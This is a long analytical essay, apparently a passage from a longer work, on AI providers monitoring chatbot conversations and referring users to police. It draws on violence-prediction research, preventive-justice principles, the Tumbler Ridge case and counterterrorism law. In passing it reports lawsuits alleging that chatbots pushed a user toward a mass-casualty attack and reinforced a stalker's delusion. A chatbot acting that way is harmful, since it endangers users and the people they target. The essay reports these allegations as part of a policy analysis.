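By 1981 the psychologist John Monahan had concluded that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most one time in three, even for institutionalised patients who had been violent before. Researchers have since largely replaced yes-or-no judgements of dangerousness with estimates of the probability of violence over a stated period, usually based on a fixed list of factors.

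*From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (Steadman, 2000) describes one of the better results. Steadman's team followed 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital, and 18.6 per cent were violent within 20 weeks. A decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, placed nearly three-quarters of the patients in either a high-risk or a low-risk group. In the high-risk groups 45 per cent were violent, compared with 5 per cent in the low-risk groups. This was a real improvement on the psychiatrists' predictions in 1966, but more than half of the people in the high-risk groups were not violent.

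Progress since then has been slow. In 2012 the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and his colleagues pooled 73 samples, covering nearly 25,000 people assessed with various tools. Of the people rated a moderate or high risk of violence, 41 per cent went on to offend violently, while 91 per cent of those rated low risk did not. The tools are therefore much better at identifying people who are safe to release than people it is right to detain.

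A chatbot classifier may be far more discriminating than any of these tools, and its flags may still be wrong more often. Being in Steadman's high-risk group multiplies the odds of violence by three to four, while the flag in the calculation above multiplies them by 2,000. But nearly one in five of Steadman's patients went on to be violent, whereas the calculation started from a rate of one exchange in ten million. Software would have to improve by several more orders of magnitude to make up for that difference, and there is little data to train it on because hardly anybody has ever carried out the kind of attack it would have to predict.

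### Sentences for public protection

England and Wales based a prison sentence on predictions of this kind. From 2005, courts imposed "imprisonment for public protection" on offenders they judged likely to commit further serious offences. The prisoner served a minimum term for the crime itself, sometimes less than two years, and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that he was safe to release. At first, judges had to presume that an offender with an earlier conviction for a violent or sexual offence was dangerous, unless this would be unreasonable.

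The government had expected about 900 such prisoners, but courts passed the sentence on more than 8,000. Prisoners usually convinced the Parole Board by completing courses on controlling violence, but the prisons didn't have nearly enough places, so people stayed inside because they couldn't get on a course. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this made their detention arbitrary. Parliament abolished the sentence that year, but only for new cases. In 2025 about 2,500 people were still in prison under it. Around a thousand of them had never been released, and the others had gone back to prison after release, often for breaching a condition.

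Some of these prisoners would surely have hurt somebody, but nobody can say how many. The law wrongly turned an uncertain forecast into a status that the prisoners had to disprove. Unlike someone accused of a past robbery, who might have an alibi, they had no way to prove that they would not commit a crime in the future. Someone whom a provider has wrongly flagged as a potential terrorist has the same difficulty, although the consequences are usually much milder.

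### Screening people who have done nothing

All of these studies concern people who had already committed offences or become seriously ill. Prevent, Britain's programme to stop people becoming terrorists, is closer to misuse monitoring because it covers the whole population. Teachers, doctors, social workers and others refer people they are worried about. The police make a first assessment, and a local panel called Channel decides whether to offer support such as mentoring. Taking part is voluntary, and a referral doesn't give anyone a criminal record.

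*'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports 10,293 referrals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, 39 per cent more than the year before and the most since records began in 2015. The Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, or 18 per cent of all referrals. According to ASIS International, 56 per cent of the people in the adopted cases agreed to take part, which comes to about 1,000. More than a third of all referrals were of children aged 11 to 15. For the year to March 2025, the Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children and found that 79 per cent ended without the child progressing through the programme.

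The 18 per cent adoption figure isn't an accuracy rate. A case that the panel turns down may involve a child who needs a different kind of help. The cases it adopts involve people who might be drawn into terrorism, most of whom would probably never have attacked anyone. If success meant identifying people who would otherwise have killed, the share would be far below 18 per cent, and nobody could measure it. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) finds evidence that the programme helps the people it supports, but concludes that proving it reduces terrorism is inherently difficult.

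Prevent has also missed people who later killed. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. Prevent had received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021, and officials closed each one, partly because he didn't seem to have a terrorist ideology. David Anderson's *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) examines the earlier case of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014 and who murdered the member of parliament Sir David Amess seven years later. Both men were referred, but the review of their cases failed. Reviewers have to pick out one killer from thousands of troubled people who resemble him.

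The usual response to a missed case is to look at more people. The Home Office and Anderson both link the rise in referrals partly to publicity about Southport. In October 2026 Kate Dixon, an official at the Department for Education, told the public inquiry into the murders that the existing system was "not working" for schools, and called for an expanded one (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*). Wanting to look at more people is understandable, since children died and there were warning signs. But if referrals rise much faster than the number of real attackers, each referral is less likely to concern an attacker.

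It is less clear that this has happened. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* puts the share of referrals that panels adopted a year earlier at 11 per cent, so the share rose along with the total. Perhaps teachers had learned to make better referrals, or perhaps panels were afraid after Southport of turning down someone who would go on to kill. The National Audit Office found that panels were discussing more borderline cases and warned of inconsistent decisions between areas, which fits the second explanation somewhat better but doesn't settle the matter.

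Police judge many reports of suspected child sexual abuse material not to be criminal, even though this should be the easiest case for automated screening. Possessing the image is itself the crime, so nobody has to predict anything, and software can recognise known images very reliably. American platforms send their reports to the US clearinghouse, which passes them to police in the user's country. In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 of these reports and judged that a little under half had no criminal relevance under German law. Irish police confirmed only about a fifth of roughly 4,200 reports from 2020 as child abuse material.

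These figures don't mean that the software was wrong half the time in Germany or four-fifths of the time in Ireland. Some reports concern pictures that are legal in one country but not in another, and others concern family photographs on a beach or adults who look young. Many of the rest led to real offenders, so the programme has value. Still, police in one country received around 100,000 reports in one year that involved no crime. A question about a virus is much more ambiguous than a photograph and usually legal to ask, so there is no reason to expect chatbot referrals to do better.

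### The duty to protect, and the case of quarantine

High error rates don't show that a state should wait until somebody is dead. Protecting people from violence is one of the oldest reasons for having a state. Hulme (2018) argues in *Preventive Justice* that a state may legitimately act in advance as long as its aim is to provide security as a public good. He draws on the criminologist Barbara Hudson, who regarded security as the one good that freedom depends on and that nothing else can replace. If nine people in 100 million were preparing a pandemic, failing to look for them would also be an injustice, to everyone who would die.

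Most people accept that the state may quarantine someone for a couple of weeks because she sat beside a passenger with a deadly infection, even though she has done nothing wrong and is quite likely to be healthy. So neither her innocence nor the chance of error is enough to rule out coercion, and an opponent of preventive detention has to explain why a suspected plotter deserves more liberty than a suspected carrier.

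There are decent reasons to treat quarantine differently from detaining people who might commit crimes. Officials can check whether someone was exposed to a virus, and a test or the end of the incubation period shows whether that person is infected. No test exists for intentions, and there is no set period after which a suspect counts as safe, as prisoners serving public-protection sentences found. Quarantine also carries no accusation. A plotter can change his mind, whereas an infected person is contagious whatever she decides. Zedner, in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, objects to punishing people before they act partly because it denies them the chance to choose rightly and remain innocent.

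If quarantine is the precedent, it supports measures that are brief, rest on checkable facts and accuse nobody. Refusing a dangerous request meets these conditions fairly well, because the AI withholds the information from everyone who asks, and a person who meant harm can still change their mind. Reporting a named user to the police for what he might intend is a poor fit.

### Ashworth and Zedner's principles

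Lawyers have argued for centuries about when a state may punish people, but much less about when it may coerce them in order to prevent harm. In *Preventive Justice*, the Oxford law professors Ashworth and Zedner (2014) set out to fill this gap. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but argue that it also has a duty of justice, to treat people as responsible individuals with rights. When the two duties conflict, they say, prevention usually takes priority in practice. The main limits they propose are necessity, the least restrictive means, proportionality, a presumption of harmlessness, and due process.

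Not everyone agrees with these limits. In *Review of Preventive Justice*, Carvalho (2015) admires the book but objects that it largely extends the principles of punishment to prevention, without asking how far prevention has its own justification or whether the principles of punishment are part of the problem. A defender of monitoring could build on this objection by arguing that a safety check condemns nobody, so it shouldn't have to meet the standards of a criminal trial. That argument is persuasive when the check leads to a refusal, but less so when it leads to an arrest, which feels much the same to the person arrested whether it is called prevention or punishment.

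Ashworth and Zedner wrote about states, and a provider that refuses a request or closes an account isn't using state coercion. Their principles apply in full only once the police are involved. But the provider decides which users to report to the police, so it makes sense to test each of its responses against those principles.

Necessity means that coercion has to be needed to prevent a serious harm. Refusing a request for a working recipe is clearly necessary, because the answer itself would help the person cause harm. A ban is necessary only if the person is likely to keep trying and might eventually succeed. Referral is necessary when the danger would continue after the provider had done everything else it could, for instance because the user already has the materials or can get the rest of the instructions from another model. Curiosity about a forbidden subject doesn't meet that standard.

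Under the principle of the least restrictive means, the state should use a milder measure where one would work. Refusal comes first, then a warning, a restriction on one subject, a ban and finally a referral. A virologist who keeps setting off the biology classifier could lose access to some answers and keep the rest of her account. The principle also applies to how a referral is made. Unless somebody is in immediate danger, a provider can ask a specialist officer to look at an anonymous extract before it hands over a name.

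Proportionality requires that the burden on the person not be excessive compared with the harm the measure prevents. In *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice* (2013), Carol Steiker asks how far a strong version of this limit should reassure someone who distrusts preventive powers. She points to difficulties in applying it and to some less obvious costs.

Requiring a measure to be proportionate to the expected harm restrains officials least when the feared harm is greatest and the evidence is thinnest. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. A case with a 1.8 per cent chance of being real then represents about 18,000 expected deaths, and hardly any police visit, arrest or prison term looks excessive by comparison. Even an unreviewed flag, which is right once in 5,000 times, represents 200 expected deaths. An official can also make almost any measure look proportionate by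 imagining a worse attack, and a measure that has passed such a test may become easier to defend and to repeat.

Part of the remedy is to judge each step only by how much it further reduces the danger. If the model has already refused a request, a referral should get credit only for reducing the danger that remains after the refusal. That danger is close to zero for a student playing with jailbreaks, but it may be large for someone who has a laboratory and has asked the same question in forty different ways, in which case a referral can be proportionate even though he will probably turn out to be harmless.

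The presumption of harmlessness is the counterpart, for prevention, of the presumption of innocence. The state should treat each person as harmless unless it has strong evidence about that particular person. For long-term detention, Ashworth and Zedner would normally look for a previous conviction for serious violence. A refusal leaves the presumption intact, much as a pharmacist who sells arsenic to nobody passes no judgement on a customer who asks for it. A ban does judge the user, but only in a limited way if the reason is that the user broke the service's rules. A referral based on a classifier score and a reviewer's unease presumes that the user is dangerous, although almost everybody with the same score is harmless. Statistics about people who type similar sentences are not evidence about this user, so the provider would need something specific, such as a named target, a purchase or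 a date, to justify a referral.

Due process requires that people know what the state suspects them of, can answer, and have someone independent review the decision. A user whose request is refused learns of it at once and can explain or rephrase, so little more is needed. A banned user should get a reason and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Referral to the police is the hardest case, because warning a real plotter would defeat the purpose. The user therefore usually learns of the referral when the police arrive, and nobody outside the company has checked beforehand whether the suspicion was reasonable. Protection has to come instead from a judge who must approve any search, a duty to tell the person afterwards, and a deadline for the police and the provider to delete what they hold on people they have cleared.

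## How chatbot monitoring grew from blocking requests to reporting people

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia whose messages described scenarios of gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children. OpenAI's current rules on reporting users are largely a response to that decision.

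### The Tumbler Ridge decision

Software flagged the account first, and staff then read the conversations. The encyclopedia article *Deaths linked to chatbots* attributes the ban to troubling posts about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided against it because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

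The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI later found a second account that it had failed to connect with the first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Journalists published more about the conversations in September and November. In October, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, and accused executives of trying to hide and then downplay its role.

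How much of this counts against the original decision depends on what the reviewers could read in June 2025, which could not have included any planning after the ban. It also depends on how many other users wrote similar things that summer and then hurt nobody, which no outsider knows. OpenAI should have called the police about all of them if there were five, but if there were 50,000, the same rule would have sent officers to 50,000 homes, and they might not have reached this one by February.

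The police had information that OpenAI lacked. According to the RCMP, officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. Together, that history and the chats would have given much stronger grounds for worry than either did alone. I think this is the best argument for a referral in this case. Still, the police had known about the visits and the guns and had not prevented the attack, and they might have done little more with a report about violent messages.

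### From an imminent threat to a possible one

OpenAI publicly described its practice in August 2025, two months after the ban. Gizmodo reported that conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others went to human reviewers, who could report the person if they found an imminent threat.

By April 2026 OpenAI's process had more stages. The company first uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and fingerprints of known files to look for warning signs, including patterns that emerge only over several conversations. Staff who read a flagged exchange can dismiss it, treat it as a violation or pass it on. Investigators take the most serious cases and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. The test for notifying the police is still whether there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

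The extra stages should reduce errors somewhat, but the change in the criteria probably matters more. OpenAI's "flexible" criteria now extend to a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", even without a stated target, means or time. This is a much lower threshold than an imminent risk, and a reviewer could decide that almost any angry person who owns a gun meets it.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under its revised criteria. The attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, so it is hard to see what was imminent at the time. The policy still uses the word "imminent", but if it covers this case, it no longer requires that an attack be expected soon.

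A rule that requires a stated target, means and time is easy to check, but it mostly catches people careless enough to state all three, so there are good reasons to want flexible criteria. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a reviewer has applied a flexible rule properly. Repression needs a rule for choosing targets that somebody can change, and OpenAI could change how it applies this one without outsiders noticing. For example, it could double the number of people it reports without changing the wording of its policy.

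OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. It may notify parents with linked accounts when reviewers find signs that a teenager is in acute distress. In April it announced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted person who can be notified if the adult seems to need support. For someone who is ill and frightening but has no plan, a call to a relative may well do more good than a police visit. Ashworth and Zedner would also want a provider to try this kind of milder measure first, if there is time.

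### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said in October that its third-quarter referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company didn't break them down by country or agency, or say how many had led to arrests. Without a figure for any earlier quarter, nobody outside the company can tell whether the flexible criteria have raised the number of referrals.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accuse the farmer of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and to attack police officers. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that the alleged motive was to avoid paying child support. OpenAI passed his messages to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from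 his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, which would far outweigh the man's 54 days in custody. But if it is false, he was held that long on the basis of half a conversation. The missing half could matter a great deal, since the same sentence reads differently if the chatbot has just suggested writing a crime story. The case also can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI was defending, because Correio Braziliense reported the arrest on June 27, before the third quarter began.

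Two hundred looks tiny beside the 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 per quarter, or roughly 300 times as many. But the two figures count different things:

- American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, whereas OpenAI chooses which threats of violence to report.
- The larger figure counts reports, not people. OpenAI explains that it may file several for the same user or the same image, and that supplementary reports count too.
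- Child abuse reports go to a clearinghouse that reviews them before the police see them. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI went straight to the FBI.

Britain's Prevent programme may be a better comparison, because it also takes reports about what someone might do. It received 10,293 referrals in a year from England and Wales alone. OpenAI reports few people by comparison, at a rate of a little over 800 a year worldwide.

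The October announcement also restricted what ChatGPT will say about violence. It will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if the information is available elsewhere, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It will no longer reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they will also obstruct historians and journalists, but they won't single anyone out as a suspect.

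Other new measures depend on who is asking. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't defined these signs. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with somebody who seems fixated on hurting people, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures are much milder for the user than a police visit, but unlike a plain refusal, they work only if the provider keeps track of each user's behaviour.

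OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country or how many turned out to be mistaken.

### Anthropic and Google

Nearly everything public about how Anthropic came to report the woman in Florida comes from her arrest report. According to that report, she typed the threat against the sheriff's office on September 26, 2026. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun and described the situation as a "last chance". Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content, and that its human reviewers judged these messages serious enough to report. By September 30 she faced a felony charge. The sheriff says she later explained she used AI like a diary.

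Anthropic had not publicly confirmed any of this by early October. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) observes that the investigators' account broadly fits Anthropic's published description of its safeguards, which use classifiers followed by human review. That doesn't establish what happened in this case. "Key phrases" may be a detective's way of describing a classifier.

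If the arrest report is accurate, the referral is easy to defend. She had named a target and a weapon, and "last chance" suggested that she might act soon. It is harder to say whether the criminal charge fits Florida's law, which covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A paper diary kept in a drawer would not count, but a chat with Claude may, because the provider's staff can read it. In that case, monitoring would help to create the offence as well as to detect it. A court would have to decide whether the law covers such chats.

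Constantin reports that Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 10, permits the company to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". Few protesters plan to kill anyone, but some block pipelines or damage buildings, and the property wording would let Anthropic report such a plan if it considered the damage serious. There is no sign that it has done so.

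Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency disclosures, the danger of death or serious physical injury. It lists no emergency requests from the police in the second half of 2025. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), quoting Tom's Hardware, notes that this count leaves out the reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether the company reported anyone in those months, or how many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse ranging from fraud to biology, says only that the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

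Google's general policy, which covers all its services, allows it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples are school shootings and bomb threats. One lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot pushed a Florida man to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Referring users to a hotline leaves them free to decide whether to call, but it is also the response that looks weakest in court if a user then attacks somebody.

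### Why providers have a reason to report too much

Failing to report an attacker may bring a provider worldwide attention, but when it reports somebody harmless, usually only that person and a few officers ever know. Tom's Hardware counted the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals between July and September, so very few become public.

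Legal risks also mostly push AI companies toward reporting users. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University and demanded the company's policies on threats and on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

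A woman in California is suing OpenAI over a man who stalked her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges that the company deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that staff reviewed it the next day, when it included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. The suit says OpenAI neither warned those people nor suspended his access.

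If her account is right, a filter meant for mass-casualty weapons flagged a man who was a danger to particular people. Monitoring for catastrophes probably expands most easily this way, without anyone planning it. A company that looks for weapons of mass destruction will also come across stalkers, and once its staff have read the messages, it will struggle to argue in court or to a victim that the threat was not its responsibility.

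A simple calculation shows how far a provider's interests can differ from everyone else's. Let p be the chance that a user is a real attacker, L the cost to the provider of failing to report one, and c its cost for reporting a harmless person. Reporting is in the provider's interest if

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a missed attack costs the company $50 million in damages and lost business, and a needless referral costs it $5,000 in staff time. The company should then report anyone whose odds of being an attacker are better than 1 to 10,000.

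For society, the cost of a false alarm includes the reported person's lawyer and lost work, so suppose it totals $50,000. A correct referral helps society only if the police then stop the attack, but it protects the company from blame even if they don't. If an attack would do $80 million of harm and the police would stop it one time in five, a correct referral is worth $16 million on average. The odds that a referral is correct should then be at least 1 to 320 before anyone calls the police, about thirty times higher than the company's threshold.

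These sums are invented, and different ones would give a different gap. The calculation does not support reporting only people who are almost certainly dangerous, because even at 1 to 320, nearly everyone reported would be harmless.

Banks have faced the same incentive for decades, because governments fine them for failing to report suspected money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts modelled a result he called "crying wolf", in which higher fines lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators can no longer pick out the important ones. American data fitted the model. As fines rose, banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell.

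There is little sign of this at OpenAI so far. If it reported everybody whose odds were better than 1 to 10,000, the total would surely be far higher than 200 in three months. Reviewing cases takes skilled staff, and customers may leave a service that calls the police too readily. But the pressure to report has grown a great deal since Tumbler Ridge, and large damages in one of these lawsuits could increase it further.

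### Whether the old threshold was too high

The old threshold for reporting may have been too high, so more reporting isn't necessarily over-reporting. The victims' families have a strong case that it was too high, because OpenAI's own staff had read the messages and considered them bad enough to close the account. The families, some of whom have sued, believe that a company that thinks somebody is too dangerous to use its chatbot should report them.

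The judgment of the staff who wanted to call the police matters because they also see the harmless cases. They read violent fantasies all day and still thought this user stood out, so they were probably responding to something real. Their concern also went beyond one case. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) described employees raising alarms inside OpenAI in May 2026 about failures to report users who had described plans for violence. That account relies on unnamed sources, and we rarely hear about the times when worried staff were wrong.

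Research on school attacks also supports a looser rule. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 attacks. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning it, but only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. More than half had the idea at least a month before the attack. A rule that requires an explicit threat or an imminent attack would therefore miss many of them. But the study covered only people who went on to attack, so it can't show how many others talk in the same way and never hurt anyone.

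Some referrals seem to have prevented violence. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man who told ChatGPT that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she rejected him. He had bought three guns and sent her photographs of them. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking.

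He had named a victim, a place and a weapon, so a reviewer could have reported him under the old test. The same is true of the woman in Florida, if the arrest report is right. The Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed killing his own son, which also gave reviewers a specific victim. These cases show that reporting people can be worthwhile, but Tumbler Ridge remains almost the only public evidence that OpenAI needed flexible criteria.

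More reporting can also drive away the people it is meant to catch. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and found that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. He attributed this to patients no longer confiding in therapists, or to therapists avoiding dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, and it may not apply to chatbots, which are poor substitutes for therapists. Still, somebody who uses Claude as a diary may write less in it after hearing about an arrest, and may then have nobody trying to talk him out of violence.

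The evidence favours dropping the requirement that an attack be imminent but continuing to require something specific, such as a target, a weapon or steps towards getting one. This rule might still have missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, depending on what the attacker's messages contained. Any rule loose enough to be sure of catching that case would probably lead to reports on a great many people who write about violence but never commit it.

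### Canada's Bill C-34

On June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would make some of these duties law. In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the government argues that voluntary action by companies "has not kept pace" with the scale and severity of online harms. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company had set its own threshold, and nobody outside the company could review it.

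Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) sets out the main duties for operators of chatbots whose number of users exceeds a threshold, to be set later by regulation. These duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. Operators would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, including content that incites violence, foments hatred or promotes terrorism, or that it behaves harmfully, such as by posing as a doctor or encouraging suicide. They would also have to publish a safety plan and disclose the reports they receive about harmful content or behaviour.

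The duty that bears on referrals is to take emergency measures in a crisis, which DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls "crisis intervention requirements". Torys doesn't list a duty to inform the police among the operator's obligations. According to To Do Canada, chatbot services would have to be transparent about their "crisis-reporting thresholds". This suggests that companies would still decide when to report someone but would have to tell the public how they decide. The regulations could set emergency measures as mild as showing a hotline number or as strong as calling the police.

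Publishing the thresholds would be better than keeping a "flexible" rule that outsiders can't check. A careful plotter would learn little from them, because he can already guess that he shouldn't describe his plans to a chatbot.

The fines could strengthen the incentive to report. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million (Canadian) or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum fine for an offence at $20 million or 5 per cent. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, 5 per cent is $2 billion. Torys mentions no penalty for reporting a harmless person. If the regulations do require reports to the police, a company facing fines that large would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

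A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hold hearings in private, and it would have more than 30 separate powers to make regulations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to a similar commission in the government's 2024 online harms bill, C-63. He argued that it would have very broad powers with too little oversight and would not be bound by the ordinary rules of evidence. The concern about broad powers also applies to Bill C-34, because a later government might be able to widen the emergency measures by regulation, without a new law from Parliament.

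The bill contains some protection against this. The Commission would have to publish its draft regulations and let the public comment, and on some matters it would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner or the RCMP. Its inspectors would need court warrants. Public comment makes it hard to widen a reporting duty secretly, but it doesn't stop a government from doing so openly. By late August the bill was awaiting its second-reading debate in the House of Commons (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026), so members could still write the threshold for police reports into the law itself.

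## How powers made for terrorism came to be used on protest

A threshold written into law, such as the one Canada's parliament could still add to Bill C-34, restrains officials only as far as its wording does. Governments have tested such limits repeatedly in counterterrorism law since 2001. They asked for exceptional powers on the grounds that some harms are too large to wait for proof, which is much the same argument that supports misuse monitoring. They later used some of those powers, or others built on similar reasoning, against people who glued themselves to roads, parked trucks outside a parliament or held up placards.

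### Acting on harms that nobody can estimate

Police have always tried to prevent crime as well as solve it, but they ordinarily need a reason to suspect a particular person. In 2007 Zedner argued that criminal justice was moving towards a "pre-crime" society, in which preventing possible wrongs competes with, and sometimes takes priority over, responding to wrongs already committed. In such a society, officials act earlier and on less evidence.

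Precautionary policing goes further, because it doesn't require an estimate of the danger. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of records, but no such records exist for a nuclear bomb in a city centre. In *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007), the political scientists Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster argued that governments had come to treat this ignorance as a reason to act. They found that officials in the war on terror aimed for zero risk, planned for the worst case, expected irreversible damage and shifted the burden of proof onto the suspect. For example, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, then US vice-president Dick Cheney held that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

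There is a sensible calculation behind this. If an attack would do harm L and has probability p, a measure that prevents it at a cost of c is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose a police search wastes £20 worth of somebody's time and an attack would do £10 billion of damage. A cost-benefit test justifies the search if its chance of stopping the attack is greater than one in 500 million. No officer can tell a chance of one in 500 million from one in 500 billion, so the test excludes almost nobody once the potential damage is large enough.

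The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks too, and that people overlook these because they are thinking about the vivid danger in front of them. Adding the risk of abuse changes the test to

p × L > c + q × M

where q is the chance that somebody misuses the power and M is the harm that would result. If M is also vast, as it would be if the power helped a dictatorship to entrench itself, then ignoring low probabilities is as good an argument against creating the power as for it. Sunstein still favours precautions against catastrophe, provided that governments count the risks on both sides. He also warned that majorities accept restrictions on liberty too easily when the restrictions fall on an identifiable minority. Protesters are often a small and unpopular minority, so officials can easily leave them out of the sum.

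### Searches without suspicion in London

Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior officer designate an area in which police could search people without suspecting them of anything. The officer only had to consider the designation "expedient for the prevention of acts of terrorism", as the UKSC Blog's *European Court of Human Rights finds against the Government in Gillan case* explains. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court Holds that Stop and Search Powers Violate Privacy*, police could search only for articles "of a kind which could be used in connection with terrorism", and refusing a search was a crime. The limit on articles excluded little, since a terrorist can use everyday items such as a phone, a map or a bottle.

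Each authorisation could last no more than 28 days. London's Metropolitan Police renewed theirs continuously from February 2001, always for their whole district, so an exceptional local power became a permanent one covering millions of people.

On September 9, 2003, two officers stopped and searched Kevin Gillan as he cycled to a demonstration against an arms fair in east London. They found nothing incriminating. The European Court of Human Rights' *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) records his claim that the officers told him a lot of protesters were around and the police were worried about trouble. Police also searched Pennie Quinton, a journalist on her way to the same protest, and ordered her to stop filming.

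Suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, and police searched far more people in the following years. The European Court of Human Rights cites official figures showing that searches rose from 33,177 to 117,278 between 2004 and 2008. According to the Home Office, police carried out 101,248 searches under section 44 in the year to March 2010, which led to 506 arrests, none for terrorism.

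The searches may have deterred attacks, because a plotter never knew whether he could carry a bomb across London without being stopped. But no number of fruitless searches could count against this defence, so the police had no way to discover that they were searching too many people.

Britain's highest court upheld the power in 2006. The European court unanimously disagreed in January 2010, ruling that the powers were "neither sufficiently circumscribed nor subject to adequate legal safeguards against abuse" (quoted by European Sources Online). It also warned that police could misuse such a broad power against demonstrators. The court's Grand Chamber refused to hear Britain's appeal, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Stop and search powers under review as European Court reject UK appeal* (2010). The government stopped the searches that July, nearly seven years after police had stopped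 Gillan.

The replacement power shows how much the wording matters. A senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place, and the authorisation must be necessary and cover no more area or time than needed. Police first used the new power in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green, and searched about 130 people. The same forces had previously searched that many people for the same purpose in a few hours. Police may have carried out some of the searches under other powers instead, since they have several. Parliament can also pass a broader law. In 2023 it openly gave police a power to search people without suspicion for equipment that protesters use, such as glue and locks.

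### Thirty days for a roadblock in Bavaria

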